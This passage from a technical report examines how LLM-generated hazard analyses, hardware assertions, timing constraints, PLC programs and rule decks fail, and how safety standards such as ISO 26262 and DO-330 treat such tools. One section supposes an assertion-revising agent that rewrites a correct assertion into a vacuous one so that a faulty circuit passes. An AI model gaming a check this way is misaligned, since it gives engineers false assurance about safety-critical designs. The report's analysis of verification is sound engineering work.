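A separate reading of the manual addresses the source of those mistakes more directly. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without an external specification can only compare the code with itself. Konstantinou and colleagues' results support keeping the code hidden from the test writer, even when the same model writes both the code and the tests. A person's own reading of the manual is more independent still, although Knight and Leveson's experiment with programmers shows that people can also misread the same passages.

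A trusted checking engine is independent of the model in a different way, because it calculates distances instead of predicting them. It can show whether a script runs and what it reports. It can also measure a test layout and show that a margin intended to be 0.849 µm is actually 0.851 µm. But the engine runs whatever script it is given, so it can't determine what the rule requires without a trusted deck to run.

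These kinds of independence can work together. In the toy case, an engineer who knows the pad rule needs to decide only whether layouts A, C and D break it, and those three answers single out script 1. This takes less effort than reading five scripts, and it relies on the engineer's reading of the rule instead of the model's. It would not help with the 27.9% of rules for which GPT-OSS-120B wrote no correct script. If all 20 scripts share one mistake, they form a single group, so there is no disagreement to show the engineer.

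## Do generated hazard analyses, hardware assertions and control programs fail in the same way?

Generated hazard analyses, hardware assertions and control programs largely fail in the same way. All three can look finished and pass a basic check while missing a condition that matters. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that 84% of generated control programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. The files differ more in how an engineer can find the omission. An engineer can run a control program on a simulated machine and use a tool to prove some assertions for every possible input, but no test can show that a list of hazards is complete.

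### How accurate are generated hazard analyses?

Engineers have set methods for writing a hazard analysis, which usually lists causes and safeguards along with the hazards. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, they go through a plant diagram and ask what would happen at each point under deviations such as no flow, too much flow or reverse flow. In systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, they take each command a controller can give and ask whether harm could follow if the controller withheld it, gave it at the wrong time or stopped it too soon. A command that could cause harm in one of these ways is an "unsafe control action". In both methods, an omission is a missing row in a table, and the other rows don't show that it is missing.

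Three figures for language models that often appear together measure different things. The most favourable, 64%, comes from Diemert and Weber's *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023). They asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3, 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. Of the answers, 50 (64%) contained something correct and useful, and 46 (59%) contained something wrong. An answer needed only one useful word to count as useful, although every answer that counted had at least 23. By word count, only 35% of the text was useful.

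One question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could heat the outgoing water above 90 °C. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but wrongly added that the valve doesn't affect the temperature. Incoming water cools the tank, so an engineer who believed the explanation could mistakenly conclude that closing the valve while the heater is on is harmless too. Such mistakes became more common as the system grew, with about 11% of the words wrong for the simplest heater and 36% for the most complex one.

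Charalampidou and colleagues found in a 2024 study, which Siddique cites, that about half of the unsafe control actions written by ChatGPT-4 needed correction by an expert.

The third and lowest figure, 19% to 37%, is the share of scenarios that were valid in HAZOP worksheets written by four models. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave each model the same plant diagram and compared the results with an expert's worksheet. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's text, so, as with the text-overlap scores for rule decks, a worksheet could closely resemble a correct one and still be mostly wrong. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which roughly 7 to 13 would have been valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, which could mean telling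 an operator to watch a gauge where an expert would add a relief valve.

### Newer models on real car hazards

These three studies used models that are now old. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on hazards that safety engineers had already analysed for real car projects. The benchmark has 3,000 cases, 1,000 of them for testing, and all concern a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't.

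The models had to describe each hazard and rate it under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The ratings cover severity (S0 to S3), exposure, meaning how often the situation arises (E0 to E4), and controllability (C0 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). A table converts them into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or into "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. If no rating is zero, the result depends only on the sum of the three digits: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

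A mistake in one rating can therefore change the level. In one case, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h when somebody crosses the road 33 metres ahead. The experts chose C1 because the driver has a realistic chance to react. Together with S3 and E4, that gave a total of 8 and level B. The model chose C3, which raised the total to 10 and the level to D. That mistake would lead to unnecessary work, as a false alarm from a rule deck does.

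The more dangerous mistake is rating a hazard QM when it needs a safety level, because engineers may then write no special requirements for it. When the prompt included three solved examples, the models made this mistake for 14.9% of the hazards that experts had placed at A, B or C. When the prompt also asked the models to write out their reasoning, the share rose to 41.0%. For hazards at level C, the strictest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

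The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for the safety level, using an F1 score averaged so that rare levels count as much as common ones. A simple program with a few handwritten rules scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability alone, it beat 13 of the 18. Disagreement among experts probably can't explain scores this low, since two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time. However, they were reviewing existing ratings, and people rating hazards from scratch might agree less often.

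The models were much better at naming the people at risk than at describing how the harm would come about. Their best score on the descriptions was 0.200 out of 1, largely because they left out relevant circumstances. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the experts described a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a car that accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. Without the slope and the distance, nobody can judge how much time the driver has to brake. But the scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention a slope, so the model may have lost marks for omitting a detail it wasn't given.

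### Why no test can show that a hazard list is complete

In the water-heater study, Diemert and Weber combined every command with every guide word themselves, then asked ChatGPT about each combination. SAFARI also gives the model the malfunction. Both studies therefore measure how well models judge a hazard that somebody has already thought of, which is easier than identifying one.

Engineers can check a rule deck against the list of rules in the manual, but they have no such list of hazards, because the purpose of a hazard analysis is to produce one. Siddique argues that nobody can verify, before a product is in use, that an analysis includes every failure that could cause harm. Some failures are discovered only through accidents, often years after the design is final. Experts can also disagree without any of them being wrong. An unexpected robot arm movement may be a minor hazard in a supervised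 factory cell and a critical one in the home of a person with dementia.

Software can ensure that a hazard analysis covers every command on its list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates an empty slot for each combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The language model has to fill every slot with a hazard or explain why none applies. A brake controller with three commands and four types of unsafe action gets 12 slots. But the model also writes the list of commands. If it lists "apply brakes" and "hold brakes" but omits "release brakes", the tool creates only eight slots, and the completed table has no blanks to show that four are missing.

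The number of hazards listed doesn't show whether the list is complete either. With the same tool and the same three systems (an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), GPT-4o found an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 found 183. The shorter lists probably omit a lot, but the longer ones could contain duplicates and still omit something. In one run, eight of another model's answers broke off partway, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The log records the failures, but someone who reads only the table could mistake a failed answer for a considered judgement.

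Completeness can be tested if everyone agrees to treat one document as complete and correct. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* takes this approach for STPA.

Even with a closed list, the models in that 2026 paper found about 92% of the items in the answer key, and asking more times didn't raise the share much further.

An engineer could also look for gaps in a hazard list by comparing it with reports of past incidents. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a program that instead uses such reports, from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to write hazard scenarios for analysts to review. A list that covers every past incident can still omit one that hasn't happened yet, and a new kind of machine has no past incidents.

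Two independent hazard lists can be used to estimate roughly how many hazards are missing from both, with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one analyst lists 60 hazards and another lists 50, with 40 in common. The second analyst found 40 of the first one's 60, or two thirds. If the second analyst also found two thirds of all hazards, there are about 50 ÷ (2/3) = 75 in total. The two lists contain 70 different hazards, so about five are missing from both. If the analysts tend to miss the same hazards, as two language models probably would, the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low.

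### Assertions that pass without testing anything

A hardware assertion is a short statement of how a circuit should behave, such as "every request gets a reply within three clock cycles". A simulator can check for violations while the circuit runs on test inputs, or a formal tool can try to prove that no input causes one. About 80% of projects that use assertions write them in SystemVerilog, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026). Writing assertions by hand takes a lot of time (Mali and Karfa, *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, 2026), so researchers have tried to generate them from specifications.

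Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (2026), in *From Language to Logic*, name wrong signals and missing timing conditions as common faults in generated assertions. A missing timing condition can make an assertion useless. Suppose that an infusion pump's specification requires the motor to be off one clock cycle after the pump goes from running to alarm. The first assertion below is correct, and the second contains a mistake:

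```
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  (state == RUN) ##1 (state == ALARM) |-> ##1 !motor_on);

assert property (@(posedge clk)
  (state == RUN) && (state == ALARM) |-> ##1 !motor_on);
```

The part before the arrow is the condition, and the part after it is what must follow. `##1` means "one cycle later". In the second assertion, `&&` has replaced the first `##1`, so the condition requires the pump to be running and in alarm in the same cycle. The pump can't be in two states at once, so the condition never occurs and the assertion can never fail, which engineers call a vacuous pass. A formal tool would prove the second assertion for every possible input, even for a pump whose motor never stops.

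Formal proof therefore needs other checks beside it. Coverage counts how often the condition occurs. A count of zero in simulation may only mean that no test set off an alarm, but a formal tool can also prove that the condition is impossible. Engineers can then insert faults into the circuit and see whether any assertion fails, much as they damage a correct script to test a set of layouts. All four rows in this table would give a clean report on a correct pump:

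| Assertion | Does its condition occur? | Inserted fault: motor never stops | Inserted fault: motor stops 50 cycles late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Yes | Found | Found |
| Requires both states in the same cycle | **No** | **Missed** | **Missed** |
| Allows 100 cycles instead of one | Yes | Found | **Missed** |
| No assertion for this requirement | Nothing to count | **Missed** | **Missed** |

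Coverage exposes the failure in the second row but not the one in the third. Only the inserted faults expose the failure in the last row, because they don't depend on anyone having written the assertion, though somebody still has to choose the right faults.

If a trusted assertion exists, a tool can compare the generated one with it directly. *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a generated assertion as correct only if it and the reference assertion imply each other. The vacuous assertion above fails this test. The correct assertion implies it, since it is true whatever the pump does, but it doesn't imply the correct assertion. This test is much stricter than checking for valid syntax. *AssertLLM2* (2026) is another public benchmark, built around generating assertions from realistic design specifications. In ordinary work, though, a team that already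 had the reference assertion wouldn't need to generate one.

Mashnoor and colleagues use formal proof differently. Their agent tries to prove each assertion on the circuit and revises it in up to three rounds of feedback. This can fix a wrong signal name, but if the circuit itself is faulty, the agent could change a correct assertion to make it pass. For example, if a pump's motor doesn't stop, the correct assertion fails, and changing `##1` to `&&` would make it pass. Before an agent rewrites a failing assertion, an engineer should check whether the circuit is at fault.

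### A timing exception that hides a fault

Timing constraints tell a program called a static timing analyser how fast a chip has to run. The analyser adds up the delays along each path between two storage elements and reports any path that takes longer than a clock cycle. Some paths don't matter, so engineers write exceptions for them. In this example, the clock period is 2.0 nanoseconds:

```
create_clock -period 2.0 [get_ports clk]
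set_false_path -from [get_cells cfg_*]
```

The second line makes the analyser ignore every path that starts at a register whose name begins with `cfg_`. Suppose the engineer wanted an exception only for `cfg_mode`, which the chip sets once at power-up. The pattern also matches `cfg_gain`, which changes while the chip is running. If a path from `cfg_gain` takes 2.6 nanoseconds, the signal arrives 0.6 nanoseconds late and the chip may store a wrong value. The exception stops the analyser from reporting this path, so the report is empty.

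An ordinary simulation of the design wouldn't reveal the fault, because it usually treats logic as instantaneous. A simple test is to delete the exception, rerun the analyser and check that each path that appears has a reason to be exempt. An engineer can also write that reason as an assertion, such as "`cfg_gain` never changes while the chip is running", which a formal tool would disprove here.

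Omitting a timing exception only causes a false alarm. Omitting a clock is worse, because the analyser has no limit for the paths that the clock controls and may report no violations on them. Timing tools can list the paths that have no limit, so engineers can check for this kind of omission.

### Control programs that compile but misbehave

Factories run much of their equipment with programmable logic controllers, or PLCs. Many times per second, a PLC reads the sensors, runs its program and updates the outputs to motors and valves. Each of these cycles is called a scan. Chen and colleagues tested eight language models with four methods of generating PLC programs. They gave each combination of model and method the same 301 tasks and compared the generated programs' outputs with those of an existing program after every scan.

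Of the 9,632 results, 84.0% compiled and 72.1% behaved correctly, so about one in seven programs that compiled was wrong. Among GPT-OSS-120B's first-attempt rule checks that ran, more than one in three were wrong. The models and tasks differ too much for this to show that control programs are easier. When models answered directly, without extra tools, their success rate again fell with program length, from 87% on tasks whose existing program had at most 20 lines to 49% on those with more than 80.

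One of the errors was in a shift register written by GPT-4o. The program should move four bits along by one place and put a new bit at the front. In simplified form, the generated code was:

```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

The controller runs these lines in order, so the new bit overwrites `Q0` before the second line can copy the old value. All four bits end up the same. Writing the lines in reverse order would fix it. In one test, the error showed for only two scans:

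| Scan | What happens | Correct output | Output of the generated program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | Set every bit to 1 | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift in a 0 | 0111 | **0000** |
| 13 | Hold | 0111 | **0000** |
| 14 | Reset | 0000 | 0000 |

A test that checks only the final output would pass this program. Five models generated 157 programs that ran but gave wrong outputs. Checking only the last scan missed 98 of them (62%), and checking every fifth scan as well still missed 34. On a real machine, two wrong scans could last long enough to open a valve.

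The true success rate may be below 72%. The typical task has one test scenario of 15 scans, and the expected outputs come from existing programs. Chen and colleagues used a language model to help write some task descriptions from those programs. A condition that the original programmer forgot could therefore be missing from both the description and the expected result. Two engineers reviewed the tasks, which should have caught some of these omissions.

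Chen and colleagues also had each model write five programs per task and use its own tests to choose one. This raised the success rate from 74.6% to 83.3%, but the share of programs that compiled but failed also rose, from 10.3% to 11.6%. Silent errors rose by more when GPT-OSS-120B chose among 20 rule scripts.

### When the program has to move something

A control program with correct outputs can still fail if the machine does not respond as the programmer expected. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore connects generated programs to a simulated plant with grippers, lifts and conveyors. In one of its examples, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The program gives the right commands in the right order but does not wait for a sensor to confirm the grip.

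GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases, 84% of the medium cases and 25% of the hard cases, in which separate jobs share equipment. A program can complete its task and still be unsafe, so the researchers counted safety violations separately. On the hard tasks that involved positioning equipment, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety constraint in 65% of the cases that ran.

Many of these programs had passed a basic check of their format, inputs and outputs. Among cases run with accepted programs, the share that ended in failure or a safety violation ranged from 31% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 88% for GPT-4o.

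The researchers tested their evaluation with 542 deliberately faulty programs, and it caught the intended fault in every one under at least one set of conditions. This is good evidence that the evaluation detects the faults it was built for, but not that the simulated machines behave like real ones, since the researchers have not compared them with physical equipment.

Unlike simulation, formal verification covers every possible input, but it can still prove the wrong thing. A system called Agents4PLC wrote a program to pass a workpiece to a receiver, along with the properties that the program had to satisfy. The program and the properties both required confirmation that the receiver had the workpiece before the gripper let go. In the simulated plant, the receiver could confirm this only after the gripper had let go, so the program waited forever, even though it had passed all its property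 checks. A property such as "never let go without confirmation" holds for any program that never lets go, so this proof resembles a vacuous pass.

Kim, Lee and colleagues also compared four such multi-step systems, all running GPT-5.5, with a plain request to the same model. None was consistently better in the plant. The systems were adapted versions with limited budgets, so the originals might do better. Chen and colleagues omitted formal property checking from most of the systems they adapted, so their results can't show how much it helps. They did test one system, SemaPLC, with its own acceptance checks. Running GPT-4o, SemaPLC accepted 75 programs, six of which failed Chen and colleagues' tests, and rejected 42 that passed.

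### How the four kinds of file compare

| File | Is there a correct answer? | Can a computer run it? | Can anyone check that it is complete? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule deck | Yes, where the manual is clear | Yes, on any layout | Yes, against the rules in the manual, but not for unwritten rules |
| Hardware assertions | Yes, for each clear requirement | Yes, in simulation or with a formal tool | Partly, against the specification and with inserted faults |
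| Control program | Yes, though many different programs can be correct | Yes, on a simulated or real machine | Partly, against the requirements and under the conditions tested |
| Hazard analysis | Only in part, because severity depends on the setting and experts disagree | No | No, except against a list that somebody has already made |

The methods used to test rule decks carry over better to assertions and control programs than to hazard analyses. An engineer can run both on cases with known results, insert faults to check that the tests catch them, and compare both with a reference. Control programs also need tests that extend over time, because a fault may appear for two scans and then disappear, whereas a rule deck gives the same result every time it runs on the same layout.

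Most of these methods can't be used on a hazard analysis, so more depends on how people do the work. Dividing the work so that analysts make their own list of hazards before seeing the AI's draft matters more here than for a file that a computer can run.

An omission from the hazard analysis can also pass through every later check, because each later file can be complete relative to the document it came from. If nobody lists the hazard of a pump motor continuing to run during an alarm, the specification may contain no requirement to stop it. The engineers then have no reason to write an assertion for that requirement, and a control program that leaves the motor on satisfies every requirement it was tested against.

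## What do safety standards require before a generated file is relied on?

Safety standards generally allow engineers to rely on a file from an unproven tool, including a language model, if someone checks the file well enough to find the tool's mistakes. Otherwise, the engineers have to qualify the tool, which means documenting evidence that it does its job correctly. That is very hard to do for a language model, so engineers mostly have to depend on checking the file. An international specification with rules for AI-based tools was still a draft in June 2026.

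### The model, the file and the checker

The requirements differ for the AI system that writes a file, the file itself and the tool that checks it.

A generated control program runs in the finished machine, so it has to meet the same requirements as one a person wrote. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, requires a lot of documentation. A contributor to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a July 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, counted more than 50 documentation requirements for code and added that nobody would believe a language model's claim to have met them all.

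A rule deck and its checking engine together form a tool that looks for faults in layouts, rather than part of the chip, so it makes sense to assess them together. Evidence about the engine doesn't cover the deck. A certificate might show that an engine measures distances correctly, but the engine would still give wrong results if the deck set a limit of 0.16 µm instead of 0.18 µm.

The language model is one step further from the chip because it writes the rule deck, which is part of another tool. Its mistake can cause harm only if nobody finds it in the deck, the deck then misses a violation, and no later check catches the faulty layout. The standards give credit for each of these chances to stop the error.

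### How ISO 26262 classifies tools

ISO 26262, the car standard that SAFARI's hazard ratings follow, classifies software tools by two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if an error in the tool could not affect safety, and TI2 if it could introduce a fault or hide one. Tool error detection is TD1 if engineers have high confidence that they would prevent or detect the error, TD2 if they have medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise. Together the ratings give a tool confidence level, or TCL:

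| | TD1: detection very likely | TD2: detection fairly likely | TD3: detection unlikely or unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TI1: no effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: could introduce or hide a fault | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Confusingly, a higher tool confidence level (TCL) means that the tool needs more evidence. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, engineers can qualify a tool with four kinds of evidence: a record of successful use, an evaluation of how the developer made the tool, tests of the tool, or proof that the developer followed a safety standard. For the most safety-critical products, ISO 26262 favours the last two.

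The same tool can have different levels for different errors. *AI in QM* (2026), guidance from the German car industry's association, VDA, applies a simplified version of the method to a fictional program for managing machine-learning models. The program gets TCL3 for losing training records, because people usually notice the loss only when they try to reproduce a result or face an audit. It gets TCL1 for a missing backup, because other systems protect against that too. VDA offers these levels as a guide rather than a formal classification. Its method covers tools for building AI systems, not AI that writes engineering files.

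### Classifying a generated deck

Suppose a chip company asks a language model to write a rule deck for a chip in a brake controller. A missed violation could let through a wire that wears out early, so the impact is TI2 however the company uses the deck. The detection rating depends on what else the company does:

| How the company uses the deck | What could reveal a wrong or missing check | Detection | Confidence level |
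| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As the only check before manufacture, without testing the deck | Tests of the finished chips, which may miss wires that wear out early | TD3 | TCL3 |
| As the only check, after engineers have read the script | The engineers, if they notice | TD2 at best | TCL2 or TCL3 |
| As the only check, after independent tests of every rule and condition | The tests | TD1 or TD2 | TCL1 or TCL2 |
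| For quick checks during design, with the foundry's own deck run on the final layout | The foundry's deck | TD1 | TCL1 |

The model and the deck are the same in every row. Independent checking alone moves the use from the highest level to the lowest, where the company doesn't have to qualify the model.

These ratings are judgements, and an assessor could disagree with them. ISO 26262 gives no percentage for high confidence, but that rating would be hard to defend for reading alone, since programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only 39% of silent errors. The rating in the last row also depends on the foundry's deck covering the same rules. The deck doesn't cover a company's private rules, so checks for those belong in one of the other rows.

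NVIDIA's *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) classifies a language-model tool that reviews software requirements for DriveOS, the company's operating system for cars. The tool could fail to report a fault, so its impact is TI2. Di Miscio and Saracino rate detection as TD1 and expect an overall level of TCL1 because the design includes safeguards, inputs and outputs are checked, people may use the tool only in limited ways, and later development steps would catch what it misses. The tool can't edit the requirements, and engineers may not use its findings as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

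This argument depends on engineers continuing to look for problems that the AI did not report. Di Miscio and Saracino list automation bias and complacency among the risks, and they tune the system to favor false alarms over missed defects. But if reviewers came to rely on the system and read less carefully, detection could fall to TD2 or TD3 without any change to the software.

### Aviation and industrial standards

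In aviation, DO-178C covers software and DO-330 covers the tools that engineers use to make and check it. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), a tool needs qualification when an organization intends to rely on its output without full manual verification. DO-330 has five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the software is:

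| What an error in the tool could do | Most critical software (level A) | Least critical software with such requirements (level D) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a fault into the product | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a fault, if engineers used the tool's result to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Miss a fault, with the other work still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A language model that wrote a level A flight-control program would need qualification at TQL-1 if nobody verified the program, but a tool that only checked the program would need TQL-4 or TQL-5. ISO 26262 gives the same TI2 rating to a tool that could introduce a fault and a tool that could fail to detect one.

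*ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a program-verification tool of that name, says that a separate aviation standard, DO-254, governs custom chips and chips that engineers can reprogram. Engineers who follow DO-254 first establish whether someone independently assesses a tool's output. If so, the tool needs no further assessment. Engineers can independently assess a checking tool's output by comparing it with that of a separate tool, much like running two rule decks on the same layout.

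IEC 61508 divides support tools into three classes. T1 tools cannot affect the program that runs in the product, T2 tools can miss a fault in that program, and T3 tools can introduce one. A generated rule deck most resembles a T2 tool, while a language model that writes control programs would be T3. Engineers who use a T3 tool need evidence that it works as its documentation describes. Without that evidence, they need other measures to control the failures it might cause.

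So all of these standards allow checks on a tool's output to replace at least some of the evidence about the tool. Validas, which sells qualification services, likewise says on its *Tool Qualification* page that ISO 26262 typically requires qualification only where other steps don't sufficiently control the tool's errors.

This principle is harder to apply to a rule deck than to a control program, because a deck outputs a list of violations, and inspecting every entry reveals false alarms but not missed violations. To verify the output fully, the engineer has to check the whole layout another way, for example with a trusted deck. Alternatively, the engineer can verify the deck itself before use by running it on layouts that should pass and layouts that should fail.

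### Does qualification fit a language model?

A language model can give different answers to the same request. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) argued that such output doesn't fit a qualification process designed for predictable tools. He also questioned whether anyone can estimate how many false alarms an AI tool will raise and how many faults it will miss.

Engineers can make a model's answers more consistent by keeping a local copy with fixed settings. But *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that repeatable output isn't necessarily valid, and that evidence of validity does not amount to formal qualification. For example, a model could consistently write `space(0.014)` for a 0.14 µm rule, making the minimum spacing ten times too small.

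Updates are a more serious obstacle. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that engineers can reuse a tool without requalifying it under DO-330 only if its version, operating environment, requirements and qualification level all stay the same. If the tool changes, they have to analyse the old evidence and prove which parts still apply. *ESBMC* warns that each release that changes what the tool can do may require requalification. ESBMC is a conventional program, and developers of such programs can often identify the functions that an update altered. Retraining a language model, however, can change its answer to any request, so it is hard to say which old test results are still valid.

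A team could repeat all its tests after every update. Kim and colleagues' method took 11 seconds per rule, so running the roughly 3,000 rules needed to confirm an error rate of one in 1,000 would take about nine hours. It would be harder to obtain 3,000 rules that resemble the new process's rules, have trusted answers, and were not in the model's training data.

Most of these difficulties disappear if the team establishes trust in the deck rather than in the model. A finished deck is ordinary code, so its results are repeatable and it doesn't change when an AI company updates its model. The team can test one version, keep it under version control and repeat the tests only when somebody edits it. This doesn't work if the model stays in the process, for example as a reviewer that approves each new layout, because every model update could change the result.

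### New guidance on AI tools

ISO and IEC, the two international bodies behind most of these standards, published a report on AI and functional safety in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the text, which notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The report sorts AI by how people use it and into three classes by how well existing safety methods apply. Existing standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods reduce the risk enough for Class III. According to the report, deep-learning models will probably fall mostly into Class II or III. AI that engineers use only during development has its own usage levels, but these don't make up for the lack of adequate methods for Class III.

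ISO and IEC are now working on a more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a page about the first part from the German standards institute DIN, says the requirements will cover AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. That would include language models that write control programs, and probably those that write rule decks for safety-related chips.

Annex C of TS 22440 covers classifying and qualifying AI-based tools. According to Siddique, it treats an AI's outputs as correct or incorrect and then considers whether people can catch the errors, which is close to ISO 26262's approach. Validas' *Oscar Slotosch Leads Germany's Delegation for AI Tool Qualification* reported before a June 2025 meeting that the committee had not agreed whether other standards should refer to the annex or whether it needed revision.

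A comment period on the third part of TS 22440, which contains examples, ended on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* project listing. In June, ELISA Project's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) still listed TS 22440 as a draft, so its requirements could still change and assessors have no final text to apply.

Railway guidance is more developed on some practical points. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces an April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. The draft adds no new technical requirements, but it says any of the three classes of support tool can contain AI. It advises engineers to record the versions of models that change over time, and to consider keeping local copies in case a tool becomes unavailable. It also clarifies that the standard's table of software design techniques, which has an entry for AI, doesn't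 directly apply to tools that produce source code.

Other work is less specific to tools. ELISA Project's slides list a third version of the European aviation regulator's AI paper, which was then open for comment. They also list an aviation standard, planned for the end of 2026, that mainly concerns AI inside aviation systems. ISO's *Road vehicles* listing shows part of the next edition of ISO 26262 at the working-draft stage in March 2026. At the United Nations body that coordinates vehicle regulations, UNECE's *Proposal to refresh the working draft reference document* (2026) would distinguish between ways of using AI in regulated car safety systems.

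*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) reports that companies that certify products, such as TÜV and UL, have no formal criteria for accepting machine-generated evidence. After its June 2026 workshop, the ELISA Project, which works on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, described a working assumption that engineers should use AI but keep a person involved, and shouldn't count its output towards certification until the standards address it.

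### Should engineers qualify the tool or the whole workflow?

Siddique argues that testing a tool isn't enough, because the same tool can improve or weaken an analysis depending on when people see its output. This follows from the competence shadow, the idea that an AI's draft narrows what reviewers look for. A plausible but incomplete hazard list doesn't count as a malfunction under current definitions, so a tool could pass its qualification tests and still make its users worse at finding hazards.

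Siddique also points out that two hazard tables can look identical even though people thought carefully about one and barely questioned the other. Assessors would therefore have to examine how a team worked as well as what it produced. Siddique suggests they find out how people and the AI divided each task and where each safety claim came from. If the AI wrote the first draft, they should also ask for evidence that it performs well enough on similar work.

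Skitka's flight-simulator experiment supports the central point, because testing the automated aid alone would have shown how often its advice was correct, but not how often students missed events it failed to announce.

There are also good reasons to keep the existing rules. ISO 26262's detection rating already depends on what people do with a tool's output, so an assessor could reject a TD1 rating if reviewers saw the AI's draft first and had no record of finding its omissions. This would address much of Siddique's concern without a new kind of qualification. The railway committee also says in its draft amendment that standards for AI in safety-critical fields are at an early stage, and that guidance without new requirements leaves developers room to explore.

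A workflow is also harder to test than a program because people change jobs and careful reviews can become rushed near deadlines. Siddique acknowledges that no standard method exists for measuring the competence shadow, so an assessor would have little basis for passing one workflow and failing another. Strict rules could also discourage the use of helpful tools. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, warn about engineers rejecting language models without good reason as well as relying on them too much.

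LHP, an engineering consultancy, takes a middle position by treating the whole AI workflow as a tool and assigning it a tool confidence level (TCL) under ISO 26262. It expects teams to record the model and prompt behind each generated file, and it would reject a file without this record even if the content were correct. With these records, teams can trace an error to its source and find other files with the same problem, but they can't tell how carefully anyone read the file.

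Both positions depend on whether the checks around the tool work. They differ mainly over whether a planned human review is enough to justify a high detection rating. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that it isn't, unless the team has measured how many errors its reviewers find, for example by planting some.

### Do these standards reach foundry rule decks?

The standards cover many of the chips that rule decks check. The 2024 ISO and IEC report includes custom chips in its definition of programmable electronics, which it takes from IEC 61508. DO-254 covers custom chips in aircraft, and ISO 26262 has a part on semiconductors. IEC 61508's guidance on custom chips lists design rule checking (DRC) among the techniques for avoiding design faults, so an empty DRC report can be part of the evidence that a chip is safe.

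It is much less clear whether anyone applies the tool rules to the deck behind that report. There seems to be no public example of an assessor classifying or qualifying a foundry's deck under any of these standards. A chip company receives the deck from the foundry and usually can't see how engineers wrote or tested it. The company probably treats the deck as part of the manufacturing process, since it defines which layouts the foundry will accept. The tool rules apply to the company developing the safety product and don't clearly require a foundry to tell its customers that a language model wrote some of the checks.

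The requirements are clearer when a chip company generates a deck itself, for instance to check its private rules, because the deck is then one of the company's own development tools. If the company relies on the deck for a safety-related chip under ISO 26262, the company has to classify the deck and justify its claim that other checks would reveal an error.
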